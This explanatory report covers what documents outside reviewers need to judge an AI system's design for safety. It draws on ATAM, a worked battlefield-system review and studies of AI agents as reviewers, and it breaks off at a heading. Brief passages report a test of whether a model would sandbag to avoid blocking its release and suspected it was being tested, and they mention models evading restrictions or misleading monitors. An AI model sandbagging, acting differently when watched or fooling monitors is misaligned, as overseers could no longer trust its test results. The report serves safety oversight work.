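# What documentation outside reviewers need to assess an AI system's design for safety

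## What an outside review of an AI system's design is

In an outside review of an AI system's design, people who are not employed by the developer examine how the system's parts fit together and the reasons for thinking the whole is safe enough to release. They work largely from documents that describe the parts, state what the system must never do, and record why the developer chose one arrangement over another. Software engineers have reviewed designs on paper for decades, because a flaw is easier to fix before anyone has built on top of it. For AI systems, the practice is new. Most outside work on them has instead been testing, which needs different material.

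### Models and systems

An AI model is only the trained network, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to turn inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. An AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters, monitoring, permissions and human procedures. People almost never use a model on its own. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That definition is broad enough to include a model on its own, so a design review needs the sharper distinction between model and system.

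The undated essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives a small example that illustrates the usual parts of an AI system. A charity uses an AI agent, a system that works through a task in several steps, to read donor records, answer staff questions, query a database, and draft and send emails. The model writes the text and picks the next step. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation, describes the job and forbids disclosing confidential donor information. The tools are the functions the model can call, in this case the database query and the email sender.

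The remaining parts of such a system exist mainly to limit harm. An input filter screens what arrives before the model processes it, and an output filter screens the model's output before anyone receives it. Permissions determine which records the agent can open and who it can write to. A monitoring system logs what the agent does and alerts someone when the log looks wrong. A human approval step holds certain actions, such as emailing every donor at once, until a staff member agrees.

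The same model behaves differently when the setup around it changes, sometimes dramatically. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around a model a "harness". It explains that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. In a test of hacking skill by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced AI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A claim about a named model is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the configuration.

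OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the company's layers of protection as model alignment (training a model toward intended behaviour), sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is part of the model itself, so a reviewer who has just the model cannot examine the other three.

### What a safety property is

A safety property is a statement that a system, used in a stated way under stated conditions, will not cause a particular harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. In the charity's case, one safety property is that the agent does not send a donor's bank details to anyone outside the organisation.

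A capability is something the system can do, such as turning a plain-English question into a working database query. The same capability may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what the tools and permissions allow. A security property concerns resistance to an adversary. For example, an outsider who hides instructions in an incoming email cannot make the agent export the donor list. Safety and security overlap, since a successful attack would also leak data, but the agent could leak the same data by mistake, without an attack.

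A benchmark score measures how well a model performs on a fixed set of tasks. For example, the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the charity's email tool accepts outside addresses.

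Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and concedes that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. Benchmark scores may also measure fewer distinct things than the number of benchmarks suggests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that strictness of refusal, truthfulness and context-dependent harm explained most of the variation between models. All three factors describe how a model responds, and none covers permissions, monitoring or human approval.

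### Testing, design review, audit and certification

Four activities go by overlapping names, and a developer can complete one of them and give the impression of having completed another.

| Activity | Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | What does the system do when given these inputs? | A running model or system, test inputs, a scoring rule |
| Reviewing a design | If one part fails, what stops the harm? | A description of the parts and their connections, the safety requirements, the reasons for the main choices |
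| Auditing an organisation | Does the company do what it claims, and what the relevant standards demand? | Internal records and policies, interviews with staff, a standard to compare them with |
| Certifying a product | Does this version meet a published standard? | A standard with pass-or-fail criteria, a fixed version of the product, a body with authority to certify |

Definitions of the main terms vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations behind them, verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and assessment as work that involves either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Kim and colleagues take their terms from accounting. They use "audit" for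 an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that also covers the processes that led to those outcomes. A company that announces an audit may therefore mean an inspection of its conduct or a check on its product's outputs, and readers have to find out which.

The closest equivalent to design review in current AI practice is what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls a holistic review. Reviewers trace the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion, look for unstated assumptions, and ask whether layers of defence remove single points of failure or only appear to. They also look for common errors of argument, such as treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that no harm will occur. The Forum acknowledges the method's weakness, which is that documents record the intended design and the running system may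 differ from it.

Certification is the least developed of the four for advanced AI because a certificate requires an agreed standard. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, observes that without consensus standards, an independent evaluation may have to weigh many factors instead of giving a yes or no. It also lists questions that an audit should cover, including whether the documentation was sufficient for an evaluator to answer the others. An auditor should therefore record inadequate documentation as a finding.

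### Why the design matters before release

Tests cover only a sample of a system's behaviour. Suppose the charity runs 10,000 tests and the agent never leaks a record. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* separates four claims someone might then make: that no leak occurred in those tests, that the model passed the test suite, that the system will not leak in use, and that it cannot leak. The tests establish only the first two, but people go on to assume the fourth without noticing.

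If each request has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*, so 10,000 tests without a leak are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a leak rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 requests a day would leak about thirty times a day. This bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that the testers never tried.

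A model's good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere if the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it find out that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison samples.

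A system's design shows a reviewer what would stop a model's mistake from causing harm. The charity's agent, for example, could be built in two ways. In the first version, the agent can open every record and write to any address, and the only obstacle to a leak is the sentence in the system prompt, which influences the model's output but can't block an email. In the second, the email tool accepts only addresses in the staff directory. Both versions might pass all 10,000 tests. A reviewer with a list of permissions can see within minutes that one mistake by the model could cause harm in the first version, while the email tool would stop the same mistake in the second. No plausible number of tests would show this as directly, because tests reveal a missing barrier only when the model happens to fail.

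A serious objection to reviewing an AI system's design is that the design determines less of the system's behaviour than it does in ordinary software. If a design document for ordinary software specifies that a component rejects requests without a valid password, a programmer can find the lines of code that do so. A learned model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes it down in this way. A document can record the training method, the intended behaviour and the test results, but these do not settle what the model will do with the next input. Further training shifts the model's tendencies without guaranteeing any of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges a related difficulty. It treats structured safety arguments as a goal to work towards, and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard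 because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The objection is right about the model but much weaker about the rest of the system. Permissions, network isolation and approval steps are ordinary engineering, and documents describe them about as well as they describe any other software. But many filters and monitors are themselves learned models, so their descriptions have the same weakness. A capable model may also find a way past a restriction or mislead a monitor. For each barrier in a design, a reviewer therefore has to ask whether code enforces it or whether it depends on some model behaving well, and demand test evidence if it depends on a model.

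### Who reviews AI systems in late 2026

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit these institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Independent organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do similar work by agreement with developers. Others test products that anyone can buy, so they need no agreement. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products.

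These reviewers mostly examine what models can do and what they tend to do. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long unsupervised work, scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want), deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as the subjects of its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers also examine safeguards to some extent, usually from the outside. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of 78 model reports, lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed. A reader cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model or a separate filter refused the other attempts, or what would happen if one of them failed.

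Outside reviews began to change in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models, using non-public information about how the participating companies used and monitored AI internally. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should work inside developers with employee-like access, and should assess at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. As an early example, they cite a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

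OpenAI has moved in the same direction, at least in its stated plans. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company listed four areas for outside work, with independent assessment of its safety arguments first and its safeguards second. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organisations taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Both pilots reach further inside the company than earlier work did, but they still focus mainly on how models tend to behave. In NPR's *OpenAI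 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the assessors' scopes were very narrow.

### The documents a design review needs

A reviewer needs four kinds of document to judge whether the whole arrangement would work. A design description records the parts of the system, their connections and the reasons for them. Scenarios turn a broad aim, such as keeping donor data confidential, into specific events, each with a measurable required response. A tradeoff analysis records the drawbacks of each choice. For instance, a stricter output filter on the charity's agent stops more leaks but also blocks more legitimate mail. Architecture reviewers have used these three for decades, in methods such as the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) from Carnegie Mellon University. The fourth, the safety argument or safety case, comes from industries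 such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a structured argument, built from claims and evidence, that the risks of a stated activity are adequately controlled. Constantin reports that OpenAI's version must also include its assumptions, its uncertainties and any remaining risk.

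## How architecture reviews work and what they ask for

ATAM is a procedure for questioning a system's architecture, meaning its main parts, how they connect, and the decisions that determine its important properties. Reviewers judge those decisions against quality attributes, which are properties a system needs beyond its functions, such as availability, security and ease of change. ATAM's developers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published its steps, templates and a worked example, which show what reviewers read at each step and what they could not do without it.

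### Origins in SAAM

ATAM grew out of the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), which dates from 1994 and deals mainly with how easily people can modify a system. In a SAAM review, stakeholders (people with an interest in the system, such as users, maintainers and customers) describe what they may want from it in future. Reviewers sort these scenarios into direct ones, which the design already supports, and indirect ones, which would require changing it. For each indirect scenario, they list the components that would need to change. If several unrelated scenarios require changes to the same component, that component is likely to cause trouble.

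Looking at one attribute alone has a drawback, because improving it often makes another worse. Kazman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method*, complained that designers made such tradeoffs "in the dark". Their first version of the method (ATAM) was a cycle of six steps. Reviewers collected scenarios and requirements, described one or more candidate designs, and analysed each attribute separately. They then varied the design to see which results changed, and looked for elements that affected several attributes. The designers revised the architecture, and the cycle began again.

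Two years later, Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) published a fuller version in *ATAM*. They put more effort into getting requirements and design decisions from people, because they had found that the written versions were usually missing, vague or incomplete.

### The nine steps

| Step | What people do | What they work from | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present the method | The lead reviewer explains the process | A standard presentation | Nothing new |
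| 2. Present business drivers | The project manager explains the system's purpose, constraints and main quality goals | About 12 slides on the reviewers' template | A first statement of the quality goals |
| 3. Present the architecture | The architect explains the design | About 20 slides on the reviewers' template | Requests for missing information |
| 4. Identify approaches | The architect names the main design strategies, without analysis | The architecture documents | A list of approaches |
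| 5. Build the utility tree | Reviewers, architects, managers and customers turn broad goals into specific scenarios and rank them | The goals from step 2 | The utility tree |
| 6. Analyse approaches | The architect traces the top scenarios through the design while reviewers ask questions | The utility tree, the list of approaches, the design documents, standard questions for each attribute | An analysis record for each scenario, and a running list of risks |
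| 7. Brainstorm scenarios | All stakeholders propose scenarios and vote on them | The utility tree's scenarios, as examples | A second ranked list |
| 8. Analyse approaches again | The architect traces the top new scenarios | The second list and the design documents | Additions to the analysis records |
| 9. Present results | Reviewers report to all stakeholders | Everything above | Slides, sometimes with a written report |

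The template for step 3 is the closest thing ATAM has to a list of required documents. The architect fills it in with several views of the architecture, each addressing one set of concerns. One view covers functions and data flow, another the division into modules, a third the running processes, and a fourth the hardware. The architect also traces up to three typical uses and up to three likely changes through the design, and lists known problems. Reviewers send the template well before the meeting so that they don't depend on whatever the architect has ready.

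A utility tree starts from the system's overall usefulness, branches into quality attributes, and ends in specific scenarios. Each scenario must name an event, the conditions in which it occurs, and a measurable or observable response. Later practice expands these three parts into six. Participants then rate each scenario high, medium or low for importance and for how hard they expect it to be to achieve. In one example, delivering video in real time is rated high for importance and medium for difficulty. Kazman and colleagues reject requirements such as "The architecture shall be modifiable and robust" because no observation could refute them, and a requirement that an AI system "shall be safe" has the same problem.

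In step 7, a wider group of stakeholders brainstorms scenarios covering ordinary uses, expected changes, and extreme changes meant to expose the design's limits, such as half the servers failing at once. Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios and can put them all on one. Reviewers then compare the voting results with the utility tree, which mostly reflects the architects' priorities. If the wider group cares about something the architects never considered, that mismatch is itself a serious risk.

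ATAM divides this work into two phases. In the first, one to three reviewers meet the architect and one or two other people and run through the first six steps on a small scale. Kazman and colleagues report that the information is incomplete or inadequate in almost every case, so they leave several weeks for the architect to supply the rest. In the second phase, the larger group repeats the early steps quickly and then completes the process over two days. *Evaluating an Architecture*, a set of textbook slides by Bass, Clements and Kazman, describes a later form in which the second phase contains only steps 7 to 9, and preparation and follow-up are separate phases. The slides put the effort at 20 to 30 person-days for the review team and even more for the architect and stakeholders.

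### What a review produces

In ATAM, a risk is a design decision that may cause problems, or an important decision that nobody has made yet. Reviewers record the decision, the quality attribute it affects, and their reasons for expecting harm. For example, if nobody has written rules for where business logic belongs, programmers may duplicate functions and make the system harder to change.

A non-risk is a decision that reviewers judge to be sound, along with the assumptions that make it so. For example, a one-second deadline for handling messages looks reasonable if messages arrive once a second, each takes less than 30 milliseconds to process, and only one other process has higher priority. If any of those conditions changes, someone has to justify the judgement again. The same kind of record would suit the charity's email agent. Restricting its email tool to addresses in the staff directory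 is a non-risk only while the directory contains only staff, so adding volunteers or contractors later would reopen the question.

A sensitivity point is a design property that strongly affects one quality attribute. For example, the confidentiality of a private network may depend on the length of its encryption keys. A tradeoff point is a property that affects two or more attributes, so changing it may help one and hurt another. Stronger encryption takes more processing time, so the encryption level is a tradeoff point if messages have a strict deadline. By the end of the review, the team should have classified every sensitivity and tradeoff point as a risk or a non-risk.

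The analysis record ties these findings to a scenario. Kazman and colleagues describe a telecommunications switch whose main processor fails during normal operation, with a required availability of 0.999999. The record lists five decisions, including a backup processor and the absence of a backup data channel, and marks the missing channel as a risk, a sensitivity point and a tradeoff point. The "reasoning" entry gives a limit of two seconds for detecting a failure and four for switching over. A reader can calculate that the required availability allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year, so if detection and switchover together take six seconds, a sixth failure in a year would break the requirement.

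Kazman and colleagues count an ATAM review as successful if it shows which design decisions affect which quality attributes. They are "not attempting to precisely predict quality attribute behavior", because too little information exists early in a design, and they leave detailed modelling and testing for later. An ATAM-style review of the charity's agent could therefore establish that leaks depend heavily on one filter's threshold, but it could not supply the leak rate. Anyone deciding whether to release the agent would still need that figure from tests.

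### The battlefield control system review

Kazman and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that a contractor was building to help army battalions direct troops and equipment in real time. They call it the Battlefield Control System, and they changed some details to protect the customer. One computer, the Commander, served up to 25 Soldier computers. They all shared a single encrypted radio channel, and only one could transmit at a time.

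The contractor's documentation at the first meeting came to two pages of diagrams. These showed broad data flows and divisions of function, but nobody could match them to actual pieces of software, and they gave no account of the design strategies behind them. The reviewers concluded that they had nothing to analyse. They postponed the analysis and sent the contractor specific questions instead, which covered:

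- how the message-handling software breaks down into modules, functions and layers
- how the software tests and monitors its own components
- what redundancy exists, how the system notices a dead component, and how a replacement obtains consistent data
- which processes run on which hardware, and how they communicate
- which components need which others in order to work
- what the database holds, how large it is, how much it changes, and what reads or writes it
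- how often the components exchange data, and how much

Each of these questions is about a fact that a competent contractor should know, not about whether the design is good. A missing answer points to a decision that nobody has made. Most would need only slight changes for an AI system, where a reviewer might ask which processes can call the email tool and how the system detects that its monitor has stopped working.

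The contractor answered many of the questions and produced four new views, which showed how the subsystems communicated, the sequences of messages, how software was allocated to hardware, and how the source code was organized. The project's management called the better documentation a major success of the review before hearing any of its findings.

In the second phase, stakeholders were mainly interested in performance and ease of change. At the first meeting, the contractor had been worrying about future changes to message formats and had offered no scenarios about availability or performance. When questioned, the stakeholders admitted that availability also mattered greatly, so the reviewers asked what would happen if the Commander failed. One designated Soldier computer kept a copy of the Commander's data and would take over, but the design could not appoint another backup after that.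 Two accurate hits, or two particular hardware failures, would disable the whole system.

The requirements set no availability target and no limit on how long a takeover could take, although they had been public and "frozen" for more than two years. By the end of the review, the stakeholders regarded the missing availability requirement as a major oversight. An outside reviewer who had only compared the design with its written requirements would have missed the problem.

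The reviewers also found that the Commander and its backup exchanged far more data than any other pair of computers, so an enemy who monitored the radio traffic could locate both without decrypting a message. Extra backups would hide this pattern and let the system survive more failures. But backups that confirm every message and request missing ones use scarce radio time, while backups that only listen gradually fall out of date. This made the number of each kind a tradeoff point between availability and performance. The reviewers gave the contractor three options for adding backups, but the published account leaves out which one the contractor chose.

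This is a single case reported by the method's inventors, and nobody reviewed the same design by another method for comparison, so it cannot show how often ATAM finds serious flaws or how many it misses. But the main finding does not depend on trusting the reviewers, because anyone who reads the design description can confirm that the system had one backup and no way to create another.

### Recalculating a conclusion from its stated parameters

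A Soldier computer that became the Commander had to collect data from headquarters and the 24 remaining Soldiers. The reviewers also calculated how long this takeover would occupy the radio, which carried 9,600 bits per second.

| Data to collect | Amount | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mission plans | 280 kilobits | 29.17 |
| Updates to the environmental database | 66 kilobits | 6.88 |
| Issued orders | 18 kilobits for each of 24 Soldiers | 45.00 |
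| Locations and status | 12 kilobits for each of 24 Soldiers | 30.00 |
| Inventories | 42 kilobits for each of 24 Soldiers | 105.00 |
| Total | | 216.05 |

There was no official limit to compare this with, so the reviewers used the 300 seconds that the requirements allowed for starting the system. They concluded that doubling the number of missions would add almost 30 seconds and stay within that limit, but that raising the number of Soldiers from 25 to 35 would add about 90 seconds and exceed it.

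The second conclusion does not follow from their own figures. Each extra Soldier adds 18 + 12 + 42 = 72 kilobits, which takes 7.5 seconds to send. For *N* Soldiers, including the one that takes over, the total time in seconds is

T(*N*) = 36.05 + 7.5 × (*N* − 1).

Ten more Soldiers add 75 seconds, not 90, and bring the total to 291.05 seconds, just under the 300-second limit. The design first exceeds the limit at 37 Soldiers, when the total is 306.05 seconds.

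The reviewers' caution was still reasonable, because the nine-second margin is about 3% of the total and resending a few lost messages on a battlefield radio could use it up. The formula also shows a problem that the report does not mention, because the report considers each kind of growth separately. Either thirty-five Soldiers or twice as many missions would fit alone, but together they take about 320 seconds.

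The same kind of check reveals other errors. The report gives the regular updates to each backup as 59,800 kilobits every ten minutes, which would need ten times the radio's capacity. The unit must be bits, because only then is the report's next figure correct: 99.67 bits per second, or about 1% of capacity. The report also describes the 216 seconds both as the time for a Soldier to become a backup and as the time for a backup to become the Commander, but the system is out of action only during the second change. Either way, the figure excludes the time the soldiers needed to find out, by talking to one another, that the Commander had failed.

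A reader can find all this without meeting the contractor because the report gives the message sizes, the radio's speed, the number of computers and the limit. If it had given only the conclusion about 35 Soldiers, readers would have had to trust it.

Documents for AI systems need the same kind of detail. Suppose that, according to the charity's documents, a staff member checks every bulk email before it goes out, there are 400 of these emails a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. An outsider can work out that the checks would take more than 13 hours a day. Either the checks are much shorter than two minutes or several people share the work, and the reviewer can ask which is true.

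### Making reviewers use the documents

Good documents are of little use if reviewers only skim them. David Parnas and David Weiss addressed this problem in *Active Design Reviews* (1985), which drew on their work on flight software for a US Navy aircraft. In a conventional review, the developer gives everyone many documents and then holds a large meeting. Reviewers read what they have time for and comment on what they happen to notice. If a part draws no comments, nobody can tell whether it is sound or no one read it.

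In an active design review, the designers divide the work into several small reviews, each with a limited purpose, and choose reviewers with the relevant expertise. They give each reviewer a questionnaire that can be completed only by using the documents. For example, they ask the reviewer to write down which errors can occur when a program calls a particular function, rather than whether the list of error conditions is complete. They may also ask for a short piece of code that uses the design to do a given job. The designers then read the answers and discuss them with the reviewer. A wrong answer means the design has a fault, the document is unclear, or the reviewer has misunderstood something that others will probably misunderstand too.

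A reviewer asked whether the charity's agent has adequate permissions can easily just say yes. It would be more useful to ask the reviewer to list every route by which text from a donor record could reach an outside address, and to name the component that blocks each route. If two reviewers produce different lists from the same documents, the documents are ambiguous or incomplete, even if one list is correct.

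In the original method, the designers write the questions. This works well when they want to find their own mistakes, but a developer that wants approval could write questions that steer reviewers away from the weakest part of the design. In an independent safety review, the outside reviewers should therefore write the questions themselves or exchange them with a second outside team.

### AI agents as reviewers

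Reviews of this kind take a lot of expert time, which is one reason to consider giving some of the work to AI. In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) tested how well current methods work when AI does the reviewing. They selected 39 published case studies with enough detail, 18 using ATAM and 21 using SAAM. A language model converted each one into a structured summary that separated what the human reviewers had known at the start from what they had found. Two of the researchers checked every summary, restoring missing scenarios in seven and removing invented details from two.

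Four AI agents, playing the customer, manager, architect and review team, then reviewed each system using the first part of its summary. They worked on a shared file, where one agent could reject another's proposal and send it back for revision. The researchers ran the process with three models and compared the results with the human findings.

Two of the researchers also rated the agents' reports from 1 to 5. On the ATAM cases, the models' average scores ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 for relevance but only from 3.2 to 3.6 for completeness. The paper's summary gives 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but these are the best single results in each category and come from different models and review methods. The raters were on the team that built the system, so the scores may be generous.

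The most expensive run cost about $0.40, whereas Kakran and colleagues estimate that a human ATAM review costs $5,000 to $10,000. Most set-ups averaged under five minutes, although one took about six and a half minutes on the SAAM cases.

The agents' main weakness was ranking what they found. They listed more risks and scenarios than the human teams had, but often put minor details, such as mismatched software dependencies, ahead of structural problems. They sometimes found things that people had missed. In a review of a military simulation called Wargame 2000, one model listed the time and cost of realistic missile simulations, a serious concern missing from the original study.

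An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft Copilot with seven groups of students who had used ATAM in a university course. Copilot listed more tradeoffs than every group and more risks than most. But some of its tradeoffs involved cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore, and nobody ranked the extra risks by severity, so Copilot's longer lists were not necessarily better.

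The quality of the agents' work also depended heavily on the descriptions they were given. Kakran and colleagues found that when a description was sparse, the agents fell back on generic requirements that could apply to almost any system. The agents did better on ATAM cases whose summaries included scenarios people had already proposed. The researchers acknowledge that clean summaries of academic papers are probably a best case, since real reviewers face missing, contradictory and disorganised documents.

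That limitation is serious because the decisive work in the battlefield review was recognising that two pages of diagrams were inadequate and deciding what to ask for. The summaries given to the ATAM agents had space for the questions that human reviewers had asked in the first phase, so the humans may already have done part of that work. The experiment shows that agents can fill in much of an ATAM report from a good description, but it does not test whether they would notice when a description is inadequate.

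Judging which of several plans is better seems to be harder for AI models than listing possible problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment on written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Most other models did little better than chance.

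Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is too wide to rank the models reliably, but the results still give good reason to doubt that any of them matches the researchers.

A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both people and models, since the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computation and no web search. This is a reasonable criticism if the test is meant to measure the best that either can do. A research proposal also differs from a system design, which gives a reviewer parts to trace and numbers to check.

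*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and paired with the original reviewers' scores for soundness. Leading models approved weak proposals 74% of the time, and stricter instructions mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections.

For now, an outside reviewer could sensibly use AI agents to draft scenarios and suggest possible risks, but people should decide which risks matter and whether the documents are good enough. Kakran and colleagues take much the same view and describe their agents as drafting tools.

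In the TASTE experiment, human reviewers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgements in which they had strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. An active design review would catch such misreadings early, because reviewers have to write down answers that someone else can check.

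### Reviewing without the architect's help

ATAM depends on cooperation. Kazman and colleagues want participants to approach it as "non-adversarial teamwork", and Bass and colleagues insist that the architect "must willingly participate". The review team comes from outside the project but may belong to the same company. The team's client normally wants to find problems while they are cheap to fix.

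An outside reviewer of an AI system's safety may have none of these advantages. The developer may want a favourable result before a launch date, limit access to its engineers, or withhold details that it considers commercially sensitive. The reviewer then can't determine through careful reading alone whether to believe the documents. Even if they are true, the reviewer lacks the person who does most of the explaining in steps 3, 4, 6 and 8.

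When reviewers can't question the architect, the documents have to contain what the architect would have said. For each important scenario, they should list the components involved, in order, and what each one does. They also need actual values for thresholds, limits and rates, the reasons for the main decisions, and a list of decisions still open. Open decisions are easy to overlook. When an architect says "we haven't made that decision yet", ATAM reviewers record a risk, but a written description usually leaves the subject out. Embedded assessment restores some of the conversation, though only within the agreed scope.

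ATAM's way of setting priorities also needs to change. In the battlefield review, the stakeholders alone decided which scenarios were important, and only 12 of about 40 received further analysis. For an AI system, the people voting might all work for the developer or its customers, while those who could be harmed are absent. A rare but catastrophic event could easily receive too few votes. ATAM already lets a stakeholder argue for a scenario that received few votes, but a safety reviewer needs to be able to add scenarios that nobody can vote out.

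Some of the reasoning does not carry over to AI systems either. The battlefield reviewers could calculate a takeover time from message sizes and a radio's speed, but reviewers cannot calculate how often a learned filter will miss a harmful request in the same way. That figure has to come from tests on the version users will receive.

Timing may be the hardest condition to reproduce. The battlefield reviewers could stop, ask for better documents and wait. An outside team with four weeks before a release cannot do that unless its agreement with the developer allows it to postpone its conclusions. Otherwise, it may have to judge an AI system from the equivalent of two pages of diagrams.

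## Describing the design of an AI system

The battlefield contractor's two pages of diagrams failed because they answered almost none of the reviewers' questions. A useful description starts from what its readers need to know. The international standard *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, 2022) is based on this principle.

### What an architecture description contains

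The standard distinguishes a system's architecture from an architecture description (also called a "design description"), which is the written product that expresses it. The architecture consists of the system's basic properties in its surroundings and the principles that govern how people build and change it. A system has an architecture even if nobody has written it down.

Under the standard, stakeholders include regulators and certifying agencies as well as users and builders, so an outside safety reviewer qualifies. They also include people who want the system to fail, such as attackers, whose aims designers may take into account. A concern is something that matters to a stakeholder, such as whether the charity's agent could leak bank details.

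Each view in the description addresses particular concerns, like those in ATAM's template. A viewpoint is the set of conventions for making and reading one kind of view. For example, a permissions viewpoint might require the author to list every password and access key, what holds it and what it opens. The list for the charity's agent would be its permissions view. The last element is the rationale for the design. The standard requires authors to record their key decisions and the justification for each, according to *ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010:2022*, a summary by arc42, a project that publishes templates for architecture documents.

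One diagram can't address every concern because the parts of a system are related in several ways. An arrow between two boxes may mean that one part sends data to the other, that it can control the other, or that the developer trained one on the other's output. A diagram with all these arrows would be unreadable, but one with only a single kind can mislead a reader who assumes the arrows mean something else. For example, an arrow runs from the model to the email tool in both versions of the charity's agent, and only the permissions view shows that one version can email anybody while the other can email only staff.

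Reviewers need more than an inventory of an AI system's parts. *Architecture-Derived CBOMs for Cryptographic Migration* (Hirsch and Raab, 2026) examines the inventories that companies keep of the encryption in their software. These rarely explain why an item is there, which threat it addresses or what tradeoffs its designers considered, so they are little help to someone who has to replace the encryption. Hirsch and Raab adapted the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) to link each item to a part of the architecture, a threat and a recorded decision. They have tried this only on an illustrative example, but the problem they identify also affects AI systems. A list of an agent's models, filters and tools does not show which filter protects which tool, or against which threats.

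The standard does not explicitly address whether a description is complete or correct, so a developer can conform to it and still leave out something important. ISO/IEC/IEEE suggests comparing the views with one another as a partial check. If a component appears in one view but is missing from the permissions view, either it has no permissions or someone forgot to list them. The views can also agree and all be wrong, which a reviewer can discover only by examining the real system.

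### Six views for a safety review

The standard leaves the choice of views to whoever writes the description. For an AI system, a safety reviewer needs at least six.

| View | Question it answers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Components and connections | What are the parts, and which of them does each action pass through? | Models, filters, tools, queues and logs, and the order in which they operate |
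| Data flow and trust boundaries | Where does material from outsiders enter, and what can it influence? | Every source of input, and what information each part receives |
| Permissions and reachable resources | What could the system damage if every model in it misbehaved? | Access keys, network routes, and what each one opens |
| Deployed configuration | Exactly which versions and settings do users receive? | Model versions, instructions, thresholds, size and time limits |
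| Training and alteration | How did the developer make each model, and what do the models have in common? | Starting models, training stages, data sources, rewarded behaviour, later changes |
| Human oversight | Who checks what, and who can stop the system? | Working hours, the information people see, their powers, and what keeps running after a stop |

A trust boundary is a point where material from a source the developer doesn't control enters a part of the system that may act on it. When reviewers examine the system's permissions, they assume the worst so that they can set an upper limit on the harm without predicting how a model will behave.

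### A hypothetical coding agent

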